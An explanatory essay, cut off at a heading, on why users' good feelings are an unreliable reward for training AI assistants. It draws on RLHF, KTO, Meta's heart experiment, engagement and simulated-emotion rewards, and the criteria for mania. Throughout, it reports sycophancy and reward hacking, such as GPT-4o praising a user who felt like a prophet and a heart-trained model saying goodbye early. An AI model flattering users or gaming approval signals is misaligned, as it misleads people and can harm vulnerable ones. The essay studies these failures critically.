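# Why users' good feelings are an unreliable measure of wellbeing in training AI assistants

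## Reward training, positive affect and wellbeing: the basic terms

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer people in ordinary language. The companies that build them shape their behaviour partly by rewarding replies that users like. A company can easily record whether a reply pleased someone, but finding out whether it did that person any good is much harder. How much a reply pleases someone can differ widely from how much it helps them.

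In a hypothetical case, a man has slept three hours a night for most of a week and feels better than he has in years. At four in the morning he types out a theory that he is sure will replace modern physics, and mentions that he plans to leave his job to work on it. The assistant replies that the idea is brilliant. He is delighted and clicks the thumbs-up under the reply. The click accurately records that he liked the answer. But he may be entering mania or its milder form, hypomania, in which elevated mood and energy come with worsening judgement, so training may be wrong to treat his click as a sign that the reply was good for him.

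### How ratings become behaviour

A language model starts out by learning to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The result is not yet an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a pretrained model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies the right name and then runs on into executive orders and calendar trivia. The classic method for turning such a model into an assistant, which gives Lambert's textbook its title and usually goes by the initials RLHF, has four steps:

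1. Developers collect questions with good example answers and train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people judge which is better.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. It takes in any answer and puts out a single number.
4. The assistant writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the model under adjustment is the policy.

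The reward model exists to save labour, because nobody could pay people to judge every answer that step four produces. In its most common form, training sets the scores so that the gap between two of them predicts people's choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that 73% will choose A, and if A leads by two points, 88%. The formula doesn't include the reasons for the choice, so an answer chosen because it was correct affects the scores in the same way as one chosen because it was flattering.

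Developers usually also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well. It also slows the pursuit of a badly chosen target, but it doesn't correct the target. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the cycle can repeat, with people judging the updated model's answers and developers using the new judgements to refine the reward model.

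User reactions are only one part of the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when choosing reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. How much harm a misleading "like" can do therefore depends on how much weight it has relative to the other signals.

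### Proxies, and how they slip

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about, as schools use exam marks in place of learning. Proxies tend to become less reliable once people use them as targets. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which states that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

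Reinforcement learning pushes a model strongly towards whatever raises its score. Suppose users click thumbs-up more often when a reply is correct, and also when it is flattering. Early in training, the score might rise mostly because replies become more correct, and users benefit. Once the easy gains in accuracy run out, flattery still raises the score, so training keeps adding it, and past some point the score climbs while the replies get worse. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. An over-optimised policy has improved at what the score measures, which in this example is users' approval rather than the quality of the replies.

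Sycophancy, the form of this failure that matters most here, means agreeing with or flattering the user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the user's interests. Lambert gives an example from April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. A user told the model that they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", and it answered, "That's incredibly powerful." Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such replies when it gives too much weight to supportiveness or confidence and too little to accuracy.

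Lambert mostly discusses the gap between the reward model's score and what users want, and at one point describes the true goal as "actual user satisfaction". The man with the physics theory was satisfied, and a perfect reward model of satisfaction would have predicted that. His problem was the gap between satisfaction and wellbeing, which a more accurate reward model would only reproduce more faithfully.

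### Five things that go by the name of a happy user

| Term | What it means | Usual time span | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect | Pleasant feeling at a given moment, such as joy, excitement or pride | Minutes | Ratings of feeling words "right now" |
| Mood | A longer-lasting emotional background, often with no particular object | Hours to weeks | Repeated ratings over days |
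| Satisfaction with a reply | A judgement that this answer was good | Seconds | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Engagement | How much someone uses the assistant | Days to months | Messages, session length, return visits |
| Wellbeing | How well a person's life is going for them, including health, relationships, functioning and sound judgement as well as feeling | Months to years | Life-satisfaction scales, health and functioning measures |

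These often diverge. Someone who learns from an assistant that they owe a tax penalty may feel worse and rate the answer badly, yet be better off for having asked. A programmer stuck with a faulty fix may send forty messages and like none of the replies, while another gets what she needs in one message and leaves. For the man at four in the morning, affect, mood, satisfaction and engagement are all high, but a single elevated mood could produce all of these, so they can't be treated as independent evidence that he is doing well.

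Mood also affects the ratings of people who are well. *The Benefits of Frequent Positive Affect* (Lyubomirsky, King and Diener, 2005) describes experiments in which researchers put students in a good or bad mood and then had them conduct a simulated job interview. Those in the good mood rated the applicant higher and were more likely to "hire" him or her. The psychologists warn that a happy person is likely to rate everything as positive, including her health, job and marriage. A thumbs-up therefore reflects both the reply and the state of the person clicking.

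### What wellbeing consists in

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a life is going for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Social scientists similarly distinguish pleasure, satisfaction with life, and flourishing, and have questionnaires for each.

On the pleasure account, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured an experience by its intensity and duration. A standard way to measure feelings is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), in which people rate twenty words such as "enthusiastic" and "irritable". Kirkland, Gruber and Cunningham point out in *Comparing Happiness and Hypomania Risk* (2015) that a person's temporary state differs from their trait affect, or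 how they feel on average, so the wording of the question matters.

Life satisfaction is a person's own judgement of their life as a whole. It is closely related to desire theories, on which a life goes well when it goes as the person wants. People who take the Satisfaction With Life Scale rate their agreement with five statements, including "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". By 2023, close to 90% of the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, were collecting data on life satisfaction in national household surveys (OECD, 2025).

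Flourishing accounts hold that some things are good for people beyond the pleasure or contentment they bring. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement (here meaning absorption in what one does), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Short questionnaires measure flourishing in this sense badly. On the WHO-5, a widely used index from the World Health Organization, people rate how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm and vigorous, woke up rested and found daily life interesting. An elated man on three hours' sleep could truthfully give high ratings on most of these items. To learn how he is functioning, someone would have to ask about his work, money and family, and preferably ask other people as well as him.

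The man's click is poor evidence of his wellbeing on any of these accounts. Even on Bentham's account, a week of elation has to be weighed against what follows, and lost work or a long depression could outweigh it. On the life-satisfaction account, wellbeing depends on his own judgment of his life, but his judgment in the middle of an elated night is a poor guide to how he would judge it over a year. The flourishing account includes things the click doesn't measure. The OECD treats subjective wellbeing as one component of wellbeing, alongside health, income, safety and social connections.

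### The case for trusting good feeling

Good feelings do carry some information about wellbeing, and a large body of evidence supports this. Lyubomirsky and colleagues gathered 225 papers covering more than 275,000 people. Those who reported more happiness or positive affect also tended to do better at work (an average correlation of .27, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), in relationships (.27) and in health (.32). Experiments suggest that positive affect plays a causal role. People became more sociable (.51) and more helpful (.43) after researchers lifted their mood with a film clip, sweets or a small gift. Studies that measured happiness first and outcomes later found weaker links in the same direction, averaging .05 for work, .19 for relationships and .09 for health when weighted by sample size.

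In a later, stricter study, *Positive affect during adolescence and health and well-being in adulthood* (2024), Kim, Wilkinson and colleagues followed about 11,000 American adolescents for 11 years and about 9,000 for nearly 21. They adjusted for each person's positive affect a year before the study's baseline, along with family background, health and many other factors. The third with the highest positive affect did better than the lowest third on 19 of 41 adult outcomes, including 6 of 7 for mental health but only 3 of 13 for physical health. The scale also covered whether respondents felt hopeful about the future and as good as other people, so it measured more than momentary pleasure.

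The link between happiness and length of life looks less certain, since illness makes people unhappy and also kills them. Liu, Floud and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the effects of happiness and illness in a study of British women, *Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?*. The review *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate?* reports that, among 719,617 of these women, those who called themselves unhappy were no more likely to die within ten years than those who were happy most of the time, after adjustment for other factors. A smaller cohort study, *Happy people live longer because they are healthy people*, reports a 15% lower death rate for each step up in happiness, but no significant difference after full adjustment. However, if feeling good improves health, controlling for health removes part of the effect being studied. A cheerful user is still,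 on average, a mildly good sign, and a company that ignored user reactions altogether would lose useful information.

### From many people to one

Nearly all of this evidence compares people with one another, whereas training an assistant to please is meant to raise good feelings in each user repeatedly. A pattern across people need not hold within any one of them. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, give the example of speed and accuracy. People who respond faster on a task are often more accurate, but when any one person tries to go faster, their accuracy falls. Telling everyone to go faster because faster people are more accurate would therefore increase errors.

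Fear and avoidance show a similar pattern. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* summarises data in which the two correlated positively across people, but the relation within individuals differed from person to person. Some people showed no link, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

Within-person evidence on good feeling is mixed. Lyubomirsky and colleagues cite studies in which people behaved in more desirable ways on days or at moments when they were in a better mood. But *Longitudinal associations between well‐being, hair cortisol, and self‐reported health* tracked people's departures from their own usual level of wellbeing and found that these did not significantly predict their health over the next three months.

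According to Mistry and colleagues, a group pattern carries over to an individual only if everyone follows the same statistical model and the process stays the same over time. Users of an assistant are unlikely to meet the first condition. Among 989 adults, Kirkland and colleagues found that trait positive affect correlated .57 with happiness and .24 with hypomania risk, a disposition towards later episodes, while happiness and hypomania risk were only weakly correlated (.11). A person with high positive affect can therefore be contented or at risk. The second condition fails when a mood episode begins. The man's good days may have followed decent sleep and progress at work for most of his life, but this week they follow neither.

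In their review, Lyubomirsky and colleagues define happiness by how often people feel good. They report that happy people feel mild or moderate positive affect most of the time and do not seem to have frequent intense highs. They list as an open question what stops positive affect from building with each success until it reaches "dysfunctional levels". Bad news may be part of what stops it. In some experiments, a good mood made people worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, but the researchers argue that in everyday life happy people drop a mental shortcut once they see it failing. An assistant that calls a user's mistaken theory brilliant takes away the user's chance to see it fail.

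## How user reactions are turned into reward

An assistant may learn to call a mistaken theory brilliant, depending on which reactions its developers reward. Developers have tried rewarding paid annotators' choices, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, heart emojis, conversation length, the emotion in users' words and, most recently, the feelings of imaginary users played by another language model. They need a rule to turn each signal into a number, and the details of that rule greatly affect what the assistant learns.

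### From paired comparisons to single clicks

The formula given earlier for choices between two answers is known as the Bradley-Terry model. Developers fit the reward model by making paid annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write the penalty for each choice as

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(z) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−z). If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer already leads by two points, and rises to 2.13 if the chosen answer trails by two. Training therefore changes the scores most where they were confidently wrong.

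Only the difference between the two scores matters, so anything that adds the same amount to both cancels out. That should include much of the annotator's mood, since a cheerful annotator may like both answers more than usual and still pick the same one.

Comparisons are scarce and expensive, as Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, but companies have another reason to use other kinds of feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that expert annotators follow guidelines written in advance, which may miss the goals and values of real users. The objection is fair, because an annotator who reads a stranger's question about a divorce doesn't have to live with the answer. But that distance can also be an advantage. An annotator reading the four-in-the-morning conversation, who isn't the one being praised, would see a man about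 to leave his job over an untested theory.

People who use an assistant seldom compare answers. They see one reply and can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but usually click neither. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most feedback in practice is unpaired like this. The simplest way to use it is to train the reward model as a classifier that predicts the probability of a thumbs-up for a given reply.

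Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by training a reward model on single labelled answers instead of pairs. They took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. On new pairs, a reward model trained on these labels picked the preferred answer about 3% less accurately than one trained on whole pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. Single labels can therefore work almost as well as pairs, but these labels came from annotators who had seen both answers. A live user's rating also depends on what happened earlier in the conversation, as the researchers acknowledge, and presumably on the user's mood. If exuberant users tend to draw exuberant replies and also give thumbs-up freely, the reward model may learn to score exuberant replies higher, even if the ratings were due to the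 users' temperament.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on single clicks directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, the account of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people judged a result as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and typically gave losses about 2.25 times the weight of equal gains. They also became less sensitive to differences the further a result lay from that point. KTO applies a curve of roughly this shape to replies. It starts from

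r = log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting model)

so r rises as training makes a reply more likely. The value of the reply is then

- for a liked reply: λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))
- for a disliked reply: λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here z₀ is the reference point, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the starting model. The two λ weights set how much likes and dislikes count, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Training raises the total value, so the policy becomes more likely to write the kinds of replies users like and less likely to write the kinds they dislike. Subtracting z₀ stops the policy from raising the total through crude changes that affect every reply. With the usual β of 0.1, the push on a reply is strongest when r equals z₀ and about a fourteenth as strong when they differ by 40.

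Accounts of KTO differ on how it weights likes and dislikes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents loss aversion as the point of the method, so that a thumbs-down moves the policy more than a thumbs-up. Ethayarajh and colleagues set both weights to 1 by default. They generally got their best results when the total weight of likes was 1 to 1.5 times that of dislikes, though they suggest favouring dislikes for tasks such as preventing toxic output. Neither approach helps when bad advice delights a user, because that user gives no thumbs-down.

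KTO works well for learning from clicks. In one experiment, keeping only one reply per question cut the data by 72%, and the resulting model still beat one trained on full pairs with a standard method. The flattening curve also gives some protection against mistaken labels, because a liked reply that the policy has come to treat as very unlikely hardly affects training. That protection probably doesn't apply to the man's thumbs-up, because he did like the reply and flattery is not hard for a language model to learn.

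### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues then trained a version of the Meta AI chatbot on its users' reactions. They chose the heart as their signal, which a user adds by holding a finger on a reply. They wanted a signal that was plentiful enough, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. Other options included thumbs, whether the user continued the conversation, the sentiment of the next message and whether the user came back the next day.

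To check the correlation, they looked at retention, meaning whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users who hearted a share of replies ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, while for thumbs-down it went with 7% lower odds. These figures adjust for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, among other things.

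This link is modest. If half of all users stay, 8% higher odds means that 52% stay, and ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of heart reactions. The link is also between hearts and engagement, because "long-term satisfaction" here means that people kept using the product into a second week. A person whose mood is rising could easily give hearts one week and still be chatting the next.

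Users heart only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. A classifier trained on data in that proportion could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart. The researchers therefore oversampled hearted replies until they made up 100,000 of a million training examples, or 10%. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. Any reply without a heart was therefore a negative example, whether it was an insult or a correct answer that the user relied on and then forgot about.

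The reward model learned to predict hearts well. Given one hearted and one unhearted reply, it scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated .95 with changes in the heart rate in live tests. But the researchers read the hearted replies and found mostly encouraging messages, happy endings to conversations, and factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely heart a refusal. Filtering the data for safety barely helped, so the researchers left the data mostly unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward.

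The researchers then trained three versions of a large language model, Llama 3 70B, that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, scored by a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 on safety. During training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Finally, they randomly assigned real users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

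| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain in hearts is hard to attribute to chance. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

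Han and colleagues report the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Percentages are awkward for these scores because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the gaps between them, so the zero point is arbitrary. The aggressive version scores 0.25 points below the baseline, a real but modest drop that means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to a single question about 56% of the time.

Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. "Bye" also became more common, because people often react with a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The policy learned to say "bye" before the conversation was over. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

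Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, a less noticeable change that may matter more for a user in trouble. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline reply ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the reply with the higher heart score ended by reassuring the user that tough times are temporary and offering resources. An assistant that asks fewer questions is less likely to find out that the man with the physics theory has been sleeping three hours a night.

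The researchers treat the goodbyes as reward hacking and the warmer tone as part of the improvement, but the policy learned both by repeating features of replies that had earned hearts. The goodbyes were silly enough to spot easily, but excessive praise would be harder to notice because it looks like warmth. The experiment also didn't track how users were doing. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where there is often no correct answer to check a reply against.

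Han and colleagues call the heart a practical proxy and warn that, used alone, their reward model would give too much weight to positive tone. For future work, they suggest counting a high heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high. That would probably remove the needless goodbyes, but not flattery that annotators also find helpful.

They also recommend checking the predicted rate of heart reactions before releasing any new model, alongside tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. User reactions can therefore shape an assistant even when they aren't used in training, if a company uses them to decide which version to release. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, whose effects a later section examines.

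### Staying and coming back

Developers can measure engagement without a feedback button. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour. The paper assumes that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often.

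The researchers' simplest rule labels a reply as engaging if the user answers it, so the last reply in each conversation is labelled as not engaging. A stricter version requires several more messages from the user. They also tried labelling a reply as bad if the user asked the chatbot to try again, and as good if the user gave it enough stars. The app requested star ratings for 5% of replies.

The app used these scores to choose replies, without retraining the chatbot. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies to each message, four in the first experiments, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This made conversations up to 70% longer than with the chatbot alone. In tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users, retention rose by more than 30%. Training the reward model on more user data increased the effect. With 24 million examples, conversations were about 50%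 longer, and the gains had not levelled off.

This is an obvious success for a company selling entertainment. As a measure of how people are doing, though, the continuation rule is strange because it counts every ending as a failure. If a user says good night at eleven and goes to bed, the reply before that gets a bad label, even if it persuaded the user to get some sleep. If the user stays up talking until four, the same conversation yields dozens of good labels.

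Both Meta and Chai presented their signal as a stand-in for users' enjoyment or satisfaction, but training on Meta's hearts led the policy to end conversations early, while Chai's continuation rule rewards keeping them going. Measures of engagement can also conflict with each other. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) analyses use of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. Users in the top tenth for session length had fewer sessions, and those in the top tenth for number of sessions had shorter ones. At Chai, longer conversations and better retention rose together. These findings are compatible, since the Zo analysis compares different people and Chai changed the chatbot, but they make it risky to assume that all engagement measures give a developer the same information.

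Retention has the advantage of covering weeks, but it is hard to measure because the same people have to use the same chatbot for the whole period. Irvine and colleagues measured it only for reward models that had already lengthened conversations. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals can also be much harder to predict than heart reactions. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer quick reactions, whatever they think is good for users.

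### Rewarding the emotion in users' words

Users also show their feelings in what they write and say, and researchers were using this as a reward years before ChatGPT. Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, worked with recordings of people asking an automated system for bus times. They trained a detector to label each thing a caller said as negative, neutral or positive, using the voice, the words and signs of impatience such as interruptions. They then trained a system on simulated callers, with sentiment drawn from the real recordings where possible. The system gained 20 points for completing the search and lost 10 for failing. On turns where the caller showed some sign of feeling, it received

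reward = −5 × P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

where each P is the probability assigned by the detector. On other turns it usually lost a point, which encouraged it to be quick. Adding the sentiment terms, with small penalties for repetition and interruptions, raised the success rate from 92.4% to 94.3%. Conversations also became shorter.

Rewarding users' feelings can therefore improve a system. It did so here partly because the reward for feelings mostly measured annoyance, and annoyance during a timetable search usually means that the search is going wrong. Of the 517 caller turns that Shi and Yu labelled by hand, 253 were negative, 254 were neutral and only 10 were positive, since timetable information rarely excites callers. Two delighted turns were worth as much as a completed search, but the system had almost no way to delight callers, so it earned most of its points by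 finding the bus.

Open-ended chat has no set task, such as finding a bus, by which to judge success. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected conversations between people and more than 40 chatbots. They rewarded replies that drew positive sentiment from the user, shifted the user's sentiment from negative to positive, or led to laughter, longer conversations and more typing. They wanted an agent "intrinsically motivated to produce positive reactions" in the user. The models trained this way became more cheerful and supportive, much as Meta's did six years later.

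Jaques and colleagues computed these rewards after the conversations had ended. A company can therefore take old chat logs, choose a new definition of a good reaction and train on it without asking users for anything. But the rewards also reflect whatever state the users were in. The man at four in the morning would score well on most of these measures, since he writes at length and with enthusiasm, and doesn't want to stop.

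### The feelings of simulated users

Real users are slow to respond, and an experimental chatbot can upset them, so some researchers now use a language model to play the user and score that character's feelings. Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent did this in *RLVER* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards.

The simulator starts with a character who has a backstory and a hidden aim, such as hearing sincere praise. After each reply from the assistant, it writes the character's reaction and raises or lowers an emotion score by up to ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. The character can say thank you and leave if the score reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation if it gets very low. The reward is the final score divided by 100. The assistant's instructions describe the user as a friend and give the assistant the goal "to improve your friend's mood" or bring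 the two closer.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters. Before training, it left characters with an average score of 13.3. Afterward, the average was 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top model in their comparison. The share of conversations that ended in failure, with a score below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. The model's score on a mathematics test fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6, so the training did not seriously damage its other abilities.

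During training, the model used more praise and more empathy beyond generic sympathy. It still rarely gave advice, although its advice became more effective in the best-performing version. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. They call the reward verifiable because each change in the score follows from reasoning included in the simulator's output. A reader can check that reasoning, but there is no actual person whose mood could confirm it. The researchers cite earlier work in which such scores correlated strongly with ratings of empathy and relationship quality. That is some evidence that the scores reflect whether people would feel understood, but it doesn't show whether they would be better off a month later.

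The reward depends on what the character wants, which is not always comfort. In half of the 500 training scenarios, the character wants to reflect on their part in an incident, hear a critical analysis, understand other people's actions or get workable advice, so empty flattery should fail. In 57 scenarios the character wants praise, and in 66 they want the assistant to agree that they were not at fault. An assistant that tells one of those 66 characters they share the blame will probably lose points, even if it is right.

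The researchers also built a more demanding simulator, which hid its needs and reacted well to 33% of supportive moves rather than 52%. A model trained with it scored 66.4 on the standard test, compared with 79.2 for one trained with the easier simulator. Wang and colleagues conclude that moderately demanding users may be better for training because they give the model more feedback. But they also say that the easier characters may respond well to general encouragement even when it misses what they want. An assistant trained on such characters can earn some of its reward just by being encouraging.

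*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Nanjing University and Alibaba's Qwen-Character team, partly fixes this. It scores the user's negative emotion separately from the relationship, meaning how willing the user is to trust and engage with the assistant. It covers four types of scene: comforting someone after a bad event, holding a boundary under pressure, repairing trust after a mistake, and getting to know a stranger.

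Each scene sets a starting level, a realistic success level and a clear failure level for both anger and trust. The score on each scale is the fraction of the distance from the starting level to the success level that the user has moved. Suppose a user's anger starts at 75 and ends at 52, and success is 30. The anger score is then (75 − 52) / (75 − 30), or 0.51. If trust rises from 10 to 40 and success is 50, the trust score is 0.75. The final reward is the average of the two scores, 0.63.

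With realistic targets, an assistant can earn a full score even if the user remains somewhat annoyed. This matters in the boundary scenes. In one, Lin messages a close friend late at night after a drink or two, furious about a remark at dinner. Lin wants the friend to agree that a third person was out of line and to act on it. The assistant, playing the friend, should make Lin feel heard without taking sides based on one person's account. An assistant would need to do something fairly similar for the man with the physics theory.

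Zhu and colleagues tested 15 current models, and every one left users in the boundary scenes worse off on average than at the start. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +56.5 for comforting people and −14.6 for holding a boundary, on a scale from −100 to +100. Training on the simulator's scores raised a small model, Qwen3-8B, from −21.4 to +0.2 on boundaries and from −22.4 to +22.4 overall. But the score comes only from the user's anger and trust, so an assistant that calms Lin by giving in might score as well as one that holds the boundary.

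These gains also required rewarding the assistant after every reply for the change in the user's mood and trust. When rewarded only for the final outcome, the same model scored −4.9 overall. As with hearts and retention, the quicker signal was easier to learn from.

The simulators favoured their own models, but otherwise their rankings agreed fairly well with those of 42 human annotators (rank correlation .82 for the main simulator). The annotators played the same users and chose between two assistants as soon as the conversation ended, so the agreement supports using the scores to measure how people feel at that moment. Zhu and colleagues conclude that simulated user states "provide a useful signal for both evaluation and training", which shows that researchers from at least one major developer were still pursuing emotion as a reward in 2026.

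Neither project builds its scenes around an elated user. *RLVER* gives its hidden aims to characters who are talking through a difficulty. It also has a separate test of everyday chat, but those characters mostly want to talk about an interest or wait for the assistant to lead. In *EIBench*, three of the four scene types start with someone who is distressed, angry or let down, and the fourth starts with a wary stranger. Its scale for negative emotion puts calm, neutral and positive moods in the lowest band, from 0 to 20, so a euphoric user would score much the same as a calm one.

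On the *RLVER* scale, an elated user who arrived with a score of 95 would already earn the assistant nearly the full reward. Agreeing with him would keep the score high, while doubting his theory could lower it by up to ten points with each reply. Other researchers have trained assistants on simulated vulnerable users, and a later section describes the results.

### The signals compared

The table lists the signals with the period that each one covers and the person or program whose judgement it records.

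| Source of reward | What it measures | Over what time | Whose judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | Which of two answers is better | One reading | A paid annotator's | Helpfulness reward in Han and colleagues |
| Thumbs | Approval or disapproval of a reply | Seconds | Users who choose to click | Data suited to KTO, from Ethayarajh and colleagues |
| Heart | Strong liking for a reply | Seconds | Users who choose to react, on about 0.1% of messages | Han and colleagues |
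| Continued conversation | Whether the user keeps writing | Minutes to hours | Nobody's directly; developers infer it from behaviour | Irvine and colleagues |
| Retention | Whether the user comes back | One to four weeks | Nobody's directly; developers infer it from behaviour | Used as a check by Irvine and colleagues and Han and colleagues |
| Expressed sentiment | Emotion in the user's words or voice | One turn, or a whole conversation | A program's reading of the user | Shi and Yu; Jaques and colleagues |
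| Simulated emotion | How an invented user feels at the end | Up to ten turns | A language model's | Wang and colleagues |
| Simulated emotion and relationship | Change in an invented user's distress and trust | Each turn, and up to eight turns in all | A language model's | Zhu and colleagues |

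## When feeling good is a symptom: mania, hypomania and euphoria

Mania and hypomania mostly occur in bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of abnormally high or irritable mood, and usually of depression too, with periods of stable mood in between. *Designing and testing of a health-economic Markov model to assess the cost-effectiveness* (Kleijburg, Lokkerbol and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which 0.6% of people had at some point had bipolar I disorder, the form that includes full mania. Another 0.4% had had bipolar II disorder, which combines hypomania with depression, and 1.4% had had milder symptoms that didn't qualify for either diagnosis. A developer who trains an assistant on hearts and thumbs-up ratings counts a user's delight as a success, even when a psychiatrist may consider it a symptom.

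### The diagnostic criteria

Psychiatrists in the United States and many other countries use DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Eisenhut, Sadeghi-Bahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Illuminating Hypomania in Early Adolescence*, summarise its definition of hypomania. The person has a distinct period of unusually elevated, expansive or irritable mood, together with unusually high energy or activity, for at least four days in a row. During that time they also have some of these symptoms:

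- inflated self-esteem or grandiosity
- less need for sleep
- talking more than usual
- racing thoughts, or jumping from idea to idea
- distractibility
- more activity directed at goals, for example at work
- risky activities that could end painfully, such as spending sprees

The symptoms are the same for mania, which differs in how long it lasts and how much damage it does.

| | Hypomania | Mania |
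|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | Four days | One week, or less if the person needs hospital care |
| Symptoms from the list | Three, or four if the mood is only irritable | Three, or four if the mood is only irritable |
| Effect on the person's life | Other people can see the change, but it doesn't severely impair work or social life | Severe impairment, a need for hospital care, or psychosis (delusions or hallucinations) |

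The man with the physics theory might meet the criteria for hypomania by the fifth day. He is elated, sleeping little, working long hours, convinced of his theory and planning to leave his job, all of which fit. A psychiatrist would still need to know whether he is normally like this, whether people around him have noticed a change, and whether a drug or a physical illness could explain it.

Someone can also meet the criteria without feeling happy, because irritable mood is enough. Many episodes mix mania with depression, so a person may be restless, sleepless and miserable at once. *Bipolar disorder (update)*, a British treatment guideline, cites a study of 126 people who relapsed after recovering from an earlier episode. Of these, 66 became depressed, 34 had a mixed episode or switched between depression and mania, and only 26 had mania alone.

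*Opportunities and Challenges for the Emerging Field of Positive Emotion Regulation* (Dunn, 2017) describes a study of adolescent outpatients that found a similar blend of feelings. Those with more symptoms of mania reported more joy and more contempt, while those with more symptoms of depression reported less joy and more sadness. Dunn infers that moderate joy is probably best, which is plausible, although the study compared joy with symptoms, not with wellbeing. A company that looked for mania only among its most delighted users would miss many people with it.

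### What an episode can cost

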